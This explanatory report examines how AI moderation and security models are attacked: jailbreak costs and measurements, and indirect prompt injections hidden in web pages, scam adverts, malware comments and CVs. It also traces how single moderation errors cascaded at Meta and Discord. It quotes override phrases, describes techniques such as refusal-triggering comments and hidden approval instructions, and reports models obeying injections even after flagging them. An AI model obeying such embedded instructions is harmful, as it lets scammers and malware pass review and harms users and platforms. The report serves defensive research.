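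The other way to protect a cascade is to build a better first stage. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) gave a probe a small memory of the conversation so far and trained it on over a million labelled passages. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that monitored the text. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of challenging but harmless conversations. That false positive rate would be too high if every flag led to a refusal, but it's acceptable for a first stage whose flags only trigger another check.

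Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the model that the probe guards. With the probe, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, if an attack counts as blocked when the probe flags it by the end of the answer. Recorded attacks can't be adapted to a new defence, though, so attackers who knew about the probe would probably succeed more often.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

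The best evidence of progress comes from testers outside the companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked on the earlier system across requests for help with biological weapons, while experts needed more than seven hours on the later system and had to invent a new jailbreak. The Institute expects a novice would take far longer. Still, it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

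Two systems are a small sample, and the time to find a jailbreak depends partly on luck. More recently, the Institute's testers took a similar time on a different subject, needing about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Protection also varies widely by subject. Companies had invested less in protecting subjects other than biology, and the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks in those subjects much more easily. Some extra classifiers cover only one subject. Subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to guard without annoying honest users. Even within a subject, some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

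The time needed to jailbreak the latest models also varies by provider, from about 30 minutes to five hours, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the Institute's red team. Buying a more capable model doesn't solve the problem. The Institute found almost no relationship between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning the score accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance).

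### Results for models released in 2026

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured the cost of a jailbreak in dollars. They combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into attacks on four models. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five subjects, covering cyberattacks and several types of weapon.

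| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen with expert guidance | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. When none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so if the 1,000 were a fair sample, 300,000 combinations could still be working jailbreaks. FAR.AI warns in its summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that withstanding the attacks "is not a certificate of safety".

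The test also left out adaptive attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) included them and used 7,826 harmful requests. Both models stopped nearly all attacks that used a fixed disguise, and most successful attacks kept adjusting to the model's replies. In June, the month before FAR.AI's test, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported a successful jailbreak. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness by July, or the jailbreak may have used a technique that wasn't among FAR.AI's 67.

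For the newest models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. In reports from November 2026, the rate for chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. One success is far from a universal jailbreak, and a persistent attacker risks losing their account.

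### How far a price of attack can be trusted

Red-teaming shows whether a particular group of people, with particular tools and a set amount of time, broke a system. This gives an estimate of how much effort an attack takes. It can't show that no jailbreak exists, since experts broke Anthropic's earlier cascade after the bounty programme had failed to. Total hours can also mislead, because participants in a bounty programme may explore less in 1,700 combined hours than one specialist does in a few weeks.

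Attacks need fewer queries as tools improve. Alfano and colleagues tested two automated attackers on the same 100 harmful goals, against the same model defences. An older method needed 131 queries per goal to achieve half of them, while their new one needed 30. The UK AI Security Institute warned in November 2026 that the choice of attack policy can make tests of monitoring systems misleading, so a reassuring result may mean only that the testers picked a weak attack.

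Finding a jailbreak can also take much longer than using one. An expert might spend seven hours on a universal jailbreak and then post it online, where anyone could copy it in minutes until the company fixed the weakness. A company that finds and fixes jailbreaks within a day could therefore be safer than one whose model takes twice as long to break but stays vulnerable for a month.

An attack cost is also hard to interpret without the model's refusal rate on harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on refusing harmful requests, including under attack, and on answering harmless ones.

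Jailbreaks also differ in how much harm they make possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading them by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). On that scale, the attack that cut Claude Opus 4's science score to 32% would presumably rate as less severe than one that left the model's abilities intact.

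## Manipulation attempts found on the web, in malware and in job applications

Most public evidence of manipulation outside the laboratory is of attempts, not successes. Anyone can put an instruction to an AI model in a web page, a file or a CV, and researchers who find it months later can show that someone tried to manipulate a model. To show that the attempt worked, they would also need the verdict of the system that read the instruction, and good reason to think the verdict would have been different without it.

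### Searching 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for prompt injections in about half of the October 2025 archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the public web. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, and used software to look for them in pages from 1.2 billion addresses. Many of the 27,860 matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers divided up the matches, labelled similar ones in groups, and kept only text that served as an instruction to an AI system.

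That left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387. The table lists their apparent purposes. Some instructions appear under more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
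| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a page, product or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Most of these instructions have little to do with moderation. The most common, with 3,504 copies, is to return random numbers. Many site owners seem mainly to want AI companies to stop collecting their pages. Some job applications contain an instruction for any AI applicant to include a phrase that would give it away. The promotional instructions come closest to manipulating a verdict, and they include 502 demands for positive reviews and 48 instructions to favour a job candidate.

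About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code or the headers a server sends with the page. Including those hidden by tiny type, text the same colour as the background or similar tricks, 87% were hidden from readers. Nearly all the instructions (95%) came from 54 templates, so a filter that matched those templates would catch nearly everything in this collection. Some of this uniformity may come from the search, which could find only phrases on its list.

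### Why the page's format mattered

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the instructions worked. They picked 100 different instructions, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats. They checked all 5,200 answers by hand.

| Format | What the model received | Obeyed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, without the page's code | 3.9% | 0.7% |
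| Snapshot | A structured description of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The code and the server's headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models obeyed in 81 runs, or 1.6% of the total. The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text.

A page's code can show that an instruction has a font size of zero, which suggests that it isn't part of the article. Converting the page to plain text removes that clue, so the instruction looks like any other sentence. A developer might convert pages to save money, because plain text is much shorter than the code.

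The longer formats often exceeded models' input limits, especially those of small models. These failures don't explain the gap, because even excluding them, models that received HTML obeyed only about 1.4% of the time. But they would be a problem in moderation, where a page long enough to make the model fail would get no verdict.

Recognising an attack didn't always prevent it from working. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and obeyed it anyway.

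The 8% figure is a poor estimate of how often a scammer could fool a moderating model. The task was summarising, and many of the instructions asked for nonsense and weren't tailored to a particular system. The averages may also include runs where the model never received the instruction, since text in a server's headers reaches the model only in the raw format.

### Google's repeated scans

Google scanned several monthly versions of the same archive, each with 2–3 billion pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek describes a similar method, in which Google searched for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. Google found that false positives were overwhelmingly common, mostly in educational material for researchers.

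The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without a starting number, the size of the increase is unclear. Google found few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers weren't yet using published research at scale, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling, but neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

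Google left social media out of its scan, and Khodayari and colleagues warn that Common Crawl may underrepresent it, so neither study can show how often people write such instructions into the posts that platforms moderate.

### A scam advert written for an AI reviewer

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a web page aimed at an AI moderator. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden messages in its code claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advert and told the AI reviewer to approve it.

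Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on one page, an advert. The attackers hid some from people, encoded or translated others, and made some appear only after the page had loaded, when an early scan might already have finished. A platform's software might strip out most of these, but the attackers needed only one to reach the model. About three-quarters of the pages with injections in Unit 42's data contained just one, so these attackers made an unusual effort.

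There is no evidence that the attack worked, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an AI ad checker in real use. The page being online doesn't show that it passed an ad review, because anyone can publish a web page, and the review decides whether a platform will run an advert that leads to it. Proof would require platform records showing that an AI reviewed the page, approved it, and would have rejected it without the hidden text.

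Attempts to bypass AI moderation made up 9.5% of the attacker intents in Unit 42's data. That share may not hold for the web as a whole, because Unit 42's data differs greatly from the collection studied by Khodayari and colleagues. Ordinary visible text made up 37.8% of the delivery methods in Unit 42's data, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm that only 236 of their 15,387 instructions were visible.

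### Malware addressed to an AI analyst

Programmers write comments in their code for human readers, and the computer ignores these comments when it runs the program. A malware author can therefore put a message for an AI analyst in a comment without changing what the malware does.

Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes an early example, malware that someone anonymously uploaded in June 2025 to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The malware contained a message apparently meant for an AI. Parts of the code didn't work, and it looked like a test. TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way* called it a very rudimentary attempt.

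Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, surveyed 84 samples from four malware families, dating from January 2025 to July 2026, for Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco. The first family, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author added a comment at the top telling AI tools that they didn't need to analyse the file because it only generated prime numbers, although the script contains no code for generating them.

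Over the next 15 months, Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts by at least four actors. The copying shows that attackers thought the comment might help, but they probably could not tell whether it did.

Talos also ran tests, in which the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the 8% for web pages, which is an average over 100 varied instructions on a different task. The tests also don't measure how often the malware got past anyone's defences.

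Fetterman may be too optimistic in arguing that the technique is always detectable because the message has to be in plain text. Some of the messages in the scam advert were encoded, and a capable model can decode many such texts.

### A request meant to be refused

Some attackers try to stop the analysis altogether. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, published in September 2026 by the security company ESET, describes a script that the Russia-aligned hacking group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads further malware, and the hackers had added a comment to it asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. ESET thinks they wanted to trigger an AI scanner's safety rules so that it would stop before reaching the malicious code.

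In *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, Markovic (2026) reports that the group typically targets transport and energy, and has passed victims on to Sandworm, hackers linked to Russian military intelligence. These are serious attackers, but ESET describes the comment only as an attempt. The comment suggests that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI scanner, but it doesn't show that there was one.

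ESET also lists attempts that other attackers placed in packages, the ready-made code that programmers download and build into their own software. Some attackers combined fake system instructions with text on forbidden subjects. Others told the model to report the package as clean, or repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times to reach the limit on how much text the model could read.

A refusal is most dangerous when the surrounding software treats it as a clean result. Consider two rules that a developer might write:

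- Block the file if the model answers "malicious". Otherwise allow it.
- Allow the file if the model answers "clean". Otherwise hold it.

The rules have the same effect as long as the model gives one of the two answers. If it refuses, the first rule allows the file (fails open) and the second blocks it (fails closed). A developer who tested the first rule only on ordinary malware would not discover this problem.

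A scanner's reported detection rate can also hide the malware it misses when its model refuses to give a verdict. Suppose a scanner receives 1,000 malicious files and normally catches 95% of them. Attackers add a comment that makes the model refuse to give a verdict on 100 of them. The model still catches 95% of the other 900, or 855 files. If the company calculates its detection rate only from files that got a verdict, the rate stays at 95%, although the scanner now catches 85.5% of the malware and lets through 145 files instead of 50.

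A missing verdict should therefore trigger another check or a review by a person. Cisco Talos' newsletter *Sorry, I can't help with that* warns that even then, the delay may give an attacker time to complete the attack. It argues that security teams should set their own limits on what their models will analyse and be able to lift particular safeguards temporarily. That would reduce refusals, but a model with fewer safeguards would also be more useful to an intruder who gained access to it.

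Older detection methods offer a simpler defence. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) points out that signature matching and rules about a program's behaviour still work on such files. The trick mainly threatens systems that let a language model decide first. The added text can even help defenders, since there is little reason for ordinary software to contain text about nuclear weapons or assurances to an AI that the program is harmless.

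### Hidden text in CVs

*Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025) gives examples from real CVs on the job site Indeed, where both researchers work. The CVs contained lines telling an AI to ignore its instructions and describe the applicant as an excellent candidate. In every case the researchers identified, the text was in very small white type that a recruiter wouldn't notice.

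The job site Indeed was considering using language models to label how well a CV meets each of an employer's criteria, from 0 (no evidence) to 4. Akdemir and Levy tested ten manipulative texts on five OpenAI models with 24 combinations of prompt and answer format, making 1,200 experiments. Each experiment covered 50 job-applicant pairs, with 485 criteria in all. The researchers compared the labels for each CV before and after inserting the text three times. They counted an attack as successful if it caused a statistically significant fall in the share of 0 labels.

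Attacks on o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, succeeded in 0.8% of experiments. The rate was 9.6% for GPT-4.1 and 20.8% for o3-mini, but 48.7% and 52.1% for two smaller versions of GPT-4.1.

The table shows the results for each mitigation. An application can place the CV in the developer's instructions, in a user message, or in a tool result, which is how a model receives data it has looked up. Tags mark where the untrusted text begins and ends. In the last column, the model also had to report whether the CV contained an attack. Each percentage is based on 50 experiments.

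| Where the CV goes | Protection | Attacks that succeeded | When the model also had to report attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | None | 50% | 54% |
| User message | None | 52% | 34% |
| Tool result | None | 54% | 34% |
| Tool result | Tags | 48% | 30% |
| Tool result | Tags, and a warning not to follow tool results | 40% | 24% |
| Tool result | Tags, and a warning not to follow tool results or tagged text | 30% | 14% |
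| Tool result | Tags, and a warning that this candidate is cheating | 22% | 12% |
| User message | Tags, and a warning that this candidate is cheating | 20% | 16% |
| Developer's instructions | Tags, and a warning that this candidate is cheating | 16% | 18% |
| Developer's instructions | The same, with the warning right before and after the CV | 16% | 18% |
| Tool result | The same, with the warning right before and after the CV | 12% | 12% |
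| User message | The same, with the warning right before and after the CV | 4% | 4% |

Tags alone helped little, but a specific warning helped a lot. With the best set-up, only two of the 50 attacks succeeded, both on the smallest model. However, in that set-up the model is told that every applicant is cheating, even the honest ones. Akdemir and Levy saw no downside to this for most of the models, but o4-mini sometimes refused to answer. They hadn't yet measured how the mitigations affect the overall quality of the labels, so the warning might still make the model less fair to honest applicants.

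An attack could also move a candidate up a ranking without counting as a success. If the researchers corrected their significance test for all 1,200 experiments, an attack would count only if it cut the share of 0 labels from about 34% to about 23% or less.

Success rates varied widely with the wording. A claim that the chief executive had personally vetted the candidate succeeded in 46.7% of experiments, compared with 8.3% for an appeal on behalf of the candidate's charity. A plain order to ignore all instructions, which is closest to most of the real examples, succeeded in 16.7%. The experiments used models that are now old and texts only in English, so the rates may not hold for current systems or other languages.

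The researchers ran the same CVs with and without the hidden text, so these experiments show that it can change a model's labels, but not that it got any real applicant an interview. Some applicants may not have known about the text, because a CV-writing tool could have added it. For that reason, Akdemir and Levy preferred to make the attack fail rather than deny service to the applicant, which other platforms might do by banning the account.

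### Why successes may be missing from the record

When an attempt fails, it may leave an alert, a refusal or a suspicious reviewer. A successful one looks like any other approval. Malware that nobody suspects is also less likely to end up in a collection such as VirusTotal's. If s is the true share of attempts that succeed, and d₁ and d₀ are the chances that someone records a successful and a failed attempt, then

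success rate on record = (s × d₁) ÷ [s × d₁ + (1 − s) × d₀].

Suppose 10% of 1,000 attempts succeed, and investigators record half of the failures but only 5% of the successes. They will have records of 450 failures and 5 successes, so the success rate will appear to be about 1.1% instead of 10%.

The web scans have a different bias because they find instructions by their wording, whether or not those instructions ever fooled a model. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss disguised text, text in other languages and instructions inside images. A site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and send everyone else a harmless page. The scans are therefore most likely to miss the more careful attackers, whose success rate could be well above 8%.

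Khodayari and colleagues found archived copies from a year earlier for some of the affected pages, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained an injection. Continued use doesn't show that an instruction works, because leaving the text in place takes almost no effort, even if it never succeeds.

The companies that report these cases sell security products, so they have a reason to publicise threats. A confirmed successful attack would be even better publicity, so Unit 42's statement that it knows of none against ad checkers is fairly credible. The statement is still weak evidence that no such attack has succeeded, because the proof would usually be in the records of a platform or its customers.

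Some successful attacks are discovered later. The harmful Chinese posts that Jian and colleagues collected had all passed moderation before users reported them. Victims of a scam advert can also complain, but nobody can tell from a complaint whether hidden text caused the approval. The platform could test this by running the same model on the page again without the hidden text, but only if it had kept an exact copy, because website owners often change their pages. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about 34% of the instructions they had found in the displayable parts were gone.

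## How one wrong verdict becomes many automated decisions

Companies rarely publish the records that would show whether an attack on their moderation worked, and parts of them tend to come out only after a large mistake. Three mistakes, at Facebook, Discord and Instagram, are documented well enough to follow from the first wrong verdict to the correction. Nobody has shown that an attacker caused any of them, but a deliberate attack could spread in the same way.

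### One cartoon on a match list

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police and depicted three officers beating someone on the ground. It broke none of Facebook's rules, yet Meta removed it 16 months later. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the body that reviews Meta's moderation, traces what happened:

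1. A human reviewer mistakenly put the cartoon on a match list of images linked to criminal organisations. Two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image went on that list.
2. Meta's software removed posts that matched the cartoon. The user's comment had three views and no reports when it disappeared.
3. The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, on violence and incitement, which was also a mistake.
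4. Users appealed against 215 of the removals and won 210 times (98%). The cartoon stayed on the list.
5. The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers. A month later, nobody had taken the cartoon off the list.
6. The Oversight Board chose the case. Meta then restored the comment and reversed all the other removals, along with the strikes (marks against an account) and limits on features that had followed from them.

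Meta told the Board how many posts it had removed but barred it from publishing the number. The Board called the number significant even for a company of Meta's size.

Ten or so successful appeals should have been enough to make someone at Meta check the entry. Across all platforms in the EU, users win about 30% of their appeals. If appeals over the cartoon had succeeded independently at that rate, the chance of ten successes in a row would have been 0.3^10, or about six in a million. Meta corrected individual posts but left the cause of the removals in place.

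An attacker who wanted to suppress a picture would need only one wrong entry. They might report the picture with a misleading explanation until reviewers listed it, or build a file whose fingerprint matches the picture's and get that file listed. Requiring two reviewers helps less if both receive the same misleading explanation. The attacker wouldn't then need to contact or even identify the people who posted the picture. Meta can also set its lists to scan existing posts, so the attack could reach posts from years earlier.

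The same method could protect harmful content. Meta explains in its response to the Oversight Board, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that it also keeps "ignore" lists of harmless material, which prevent wrongful removals and save reviewers' time. When staff find a harmless picture on an enforcement list, they move it to an ignore list. If someone tricked them into moving a scam advert there, matching copies could escape removal. There is no report of anyone doing this, but it would be worth far more to a scammer than getting a single advert approved.

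Meta's response, last updated in June 2023, described several improvements. Some teams used an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, if enough of the appeals succeed. For some lists, staff pulled out items with many appeals within 48 hours for a possible second review. How much speed helps depends on how many copies already exist:

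wrong removals = existing copies + (new copies per day × days until the entry is gone).

Suppose there are 2,000 old copies of a cartoon and users post 100 more each day. A wrong entry removes 5,000 posts if it stays for 30 days and 2,200 if it stays for two. Correcting the entry quickly spares most of the new posts, but the software may remove all the old ones in its first scan. The old posts return only if the platform also reverses the earlier removals, without waiting for each user to appeal.

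A circuit breaker also gives attackers a new target. If they can fool whoever judges appeals, winning a few could suspend a correct entry and let banned content back on the platform.

The Board asked Meta to publish error rates for its match lists, broken down by policy. Meta declined, arguing that figures for one part of a larger system could confuse people. Meta fairly noted that later steps may fix an earlier error, but in the Colombian case those steps failed too.

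### Discord's bans that survived human review

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, uses software to compare uploads with known harmful material. In July 2026 it admitted that harmless pictures had led to thousands of bans. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes the company's explanation of where the process went wrong.

| Stage | What Discord intended | What happened |
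|---|---|---|
| An upload resembles banned material | The software flags it | The software flagged harmless pictures, such as chessboards |
| The case waits for a reviewer | The user can't upload for a while | Discord banned the account |
| A member of staff reviews the case | Staff clear harmless pictures | Staff cleared the accounts |
| The review ends | The restriction ends automatically | The ban stayed in place |

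The bug affected about 8,200 accounts between May and early July. In a single weekend, it affected another 200 that had posted grid-like images. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that one banned user had posted a Minecraft screenshot. The user said Discord had flagged it as child sexual abuse material and permanently suspended the account.

Discord expected false matches and had reviewers to catch them. By its own account, the reviewers did their job, but their decisions had no effect on the bans. An audit of those decisions would therefore have found nothing wrong. To discover the problem, Discord would have had to compare the decisions with the accounts' current status.

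The bans were also easy to overlook because the bug hit only about one user in 24,000. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that Discord has more than 200 million monthly users. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026), the problem began in May, and Discord acknowledged it publicly on July 7. Discord said it had reinstated everyone, but Windows Central mentions that X users disputed this in a note attached to the company's post.

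An attacker could have exploited this accident because its trigger was easy to recognise and reproduce. Someone who noticed that grids led to bans could have started a chess discussion in a rival's group and waited for members to post pictures of their positions. Nothing in the pictures would have seemed suspicious. There is no evidence that anyone did this before Discord fixed the bug.

Discord users had already found a reusable trigger in 2023, when social media posts warned about a picture of someone eating popcorn during a video call. *Discord banned image will immediately cost you your account* (Özergin, 2023) describes uploading it from spare accounts, which Discord swiftly banned. Discord gave no explanation at the time, so it isn't clear whether the picture matched a blocklist or exposed a bug. Either way, an attacker would need only a copy of the picture, which was circulating on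 other sites, and a victim willing to repost it.

### Instagram's suspension of No Kings

The No Kings coalition organises protests against President Trump. On October 17, 2026, it held nearly 3,000 events across the United States to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account.

Meta said that about an hour later, an automated review found that the suspension was a mistake and restored the account (Business Standard, *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta*, 2026). The coalition said the page was unavailable for about 90 minutes and that organisers didn't regain full access until 5:33 p.m., four hours after the suspension.

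Meta gave two explanations. That evening, its spokesman Andy Stone said that posting, sharing or commenting at very high frequencies could trigger automated systems, and that this had happened to No Kings. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*). The next day, Stone said instead that a tool from Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at about four times the normal rate, and that Meta's security systems had classified the activity as a bot's. He didn't say who was running the tool or why.

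Legum also asked Meta whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted the company about No Kings. Meta didn't answer and referred him to Stone's second explanation. The company has called claims of politically motivated enforcement baseless. Since the first explanation was wrong and the second rests on Meta's word, the cause remains uncertain.

If the second explanation is right, the system penalized the account only for how quickly it was reading, but the penalty hid everything the coalition had published. An attacker could try to produce the same reading pattern by gaining control of a tool connected to the victim's account. If the tool is an AI agent, prompt injection might be enough, because the attacker could hide an instruction in a post telling the agent to open hundreds of profiles. This would probably be much harder for an outsider with no control over the account or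 its tools.

The outage was harmful mostly because of its timing. Ninety minutes offline would hardly matter on an ordinary day, but an attacker can wait for an election rally or a product launch. Ten days later, Meta suspended an Instagram page that Angie Nixon, a Senate candidate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that her team was posting from a rally at the time, a week before the election. The page was back by the next morning. Instagram's notice had given Nixon until April 2027 to appeal, months after the election.

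Faster review for important accounts is one response. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that Brazilian President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts before the October election. Meta denied favouring either candidate and blamed technical errors. It told the electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. That would be much faster than a month, but the No Kings page was offline for less than two hours, and most users don't get such a promise.

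### How the errors multiply

The three cases involve different software, but the errors spread in similar ways.

| Mechanism | Example | What one error can cause | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying through a match list | The Colombian cartoon | Removal of matching posts, old and new | One wrong entry |
| A penalty that moves from a post or activity to an account | Discord, No Kings | Loss of everything the account publishes | A victim who posts a trigger, or control of the account or its tools |
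| Review that comes too late or has no effect | Discord | A penalty that continues after staff clear the user | A trigger that leads to a penalty before review |
| An appeal that repeats the mistake | The Colombian cartoon | A second wrong verdict that makes the first look sound | An input that misleads both judges |

These mechanisms together can do much more harm than any of them alone. Suppose a wrong entry removes 5,000 posts, and the platform suspends an account after three strikes. If 100 people had each posted the picture at least three times and had 400 other posts, their suspensions would hide another 40,000 harmless posts that have nothing to do with the picture.

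To undo this, the platform has to delete the entry, restore the posts, cancel the strikes and lift the suspensions. Each of the three platforms completed some of these steps well before the remaining steps. Facebook restored individual posts while the list kept removing copies, Discord cleared users without lifting their bans, and Instagram made the No Kings page visible hours before the organisers could use it.

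An attacker can also get an account banned without fooling a moderating model. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that included the case of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY. After hackers seized her accounts, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, the model's verdict on it may have been right, but Meta punished the wrong person. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and messaged Meta employees, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. Her case is closer to a deliberate attack than the other three, although the hackers may not have meant to get her banned.

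Mistakes by automated customer support can also lead to moderation decisions against the wrong person. In March 2026 Meta expanded an AI support assistant that can reset passwords and began offering it to some people who had trouble logging in. Constantin reports that in May hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. If a support model gives an attacker access to an account, a moderation model may later ban the owner for what the attacker does with it.

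### When an appeal repeats the first mistake

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. Constantin reports that an automated appeal failed a week later, and Hanson received a message that she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition calling for explanations of bans and human review of appeals.

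This seems hard to reconcile with what Meta had promised that month. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) said people would "continue to play a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. That doesn't guarantee that a person reads each appeal. Meta also told the Times that its older tools had made all five bans the newspaper asked about, so these cases aren't evidence that its new language models are worse.

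Replacing the older tools won't fix appeals if the first judge and the appeal judge make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. An attacker who has prepared a post to mislead one model may therefore win or block the appeal with no extra work.

Shared mistakes also make reversal rates misleading. Suppose users appeal 1,000 decisions, of which 400 are wrong. A human reviewer who catches 90% of the wrong decisions and upholds all the right ones reverses 360, or 36%. If the platform replaces the reviewer with a model that also upholds all the right decisions but catches only half of the wrong ones, the reversal rate falls to 20%. A manager could conclude that the original decisions had become more accurate, when 160 more users had lost appeals they should have won.

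In the EU, users won about 30% of 165 million appeals over two years, so platforms reversed roughly 50 million decisions, or about 68,000 a day. But if platforms made decisions at their recent pace of 3.8 billion every 180 days throughout that period, users appealed against only about 1% of them. The other 99% could include many mistakes that users didn't contest because they lost too little to bother or didn't know how.

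At that pace, platforms make around 9 million fully automated decisions a day. If, hypothetically, 0.5% of them were wrong, that would be 45,000 wrong decisions a day.

Human review isn't always better than automated review. Meta upheld the removal of the Colombian cartoon in 2022, when it relied much more on human reviewers, and an automated review got the No Kings case right within about an hour. A second check is probably most useful when it draws on evidence that the first one lacked, such as the account's history or the outcomes of other appeals over the same picture.

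Corrections don't always last. Constantin mentions an influencer whose account Meta restored, then banned again within days over copyright, and then restored a second time.

### Meta's move to language models

Language models now do about half of Meta's content review, replacing people who used to catch mistakes. Meta said in March that it would deploy the new systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods.

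In Meta's early tests, one system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta also said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online. It had previously covered about 80 languages.

Meta's average figures are smaller. It says the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. If the 60% and the 13% measure the same kind of mistake, other categories must have improved by less than 13%, and some may have got worse, but Meta hasn't said which ones.

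The 13% is also hard to interpret without the human error rate. It could mean a fall from 10% to 8.7%, or from 2% to 1.74%. The total number of mistakes depends on how many decisions the systems make. If the error rate falls by 13% but the number of decisions rises by 15%, there are about as many mistakes as before, because 1.15 × 0.87 ≈ 1.

Meta employees have objected to the speed of the change and to the loss of people who could correct errors. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* quotes an insider's complaint that the models, without enough oversight, still removed or quietly hid harmless posts. Employees told the Guardian that some teams had shrunk by half and that the systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). One employee said that even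 people who knew someone at Meta had trouble reaching anybody who could help with a complicated case, Harrison Dupré reports. Another tried to contact certain teams and found they no longer existed.

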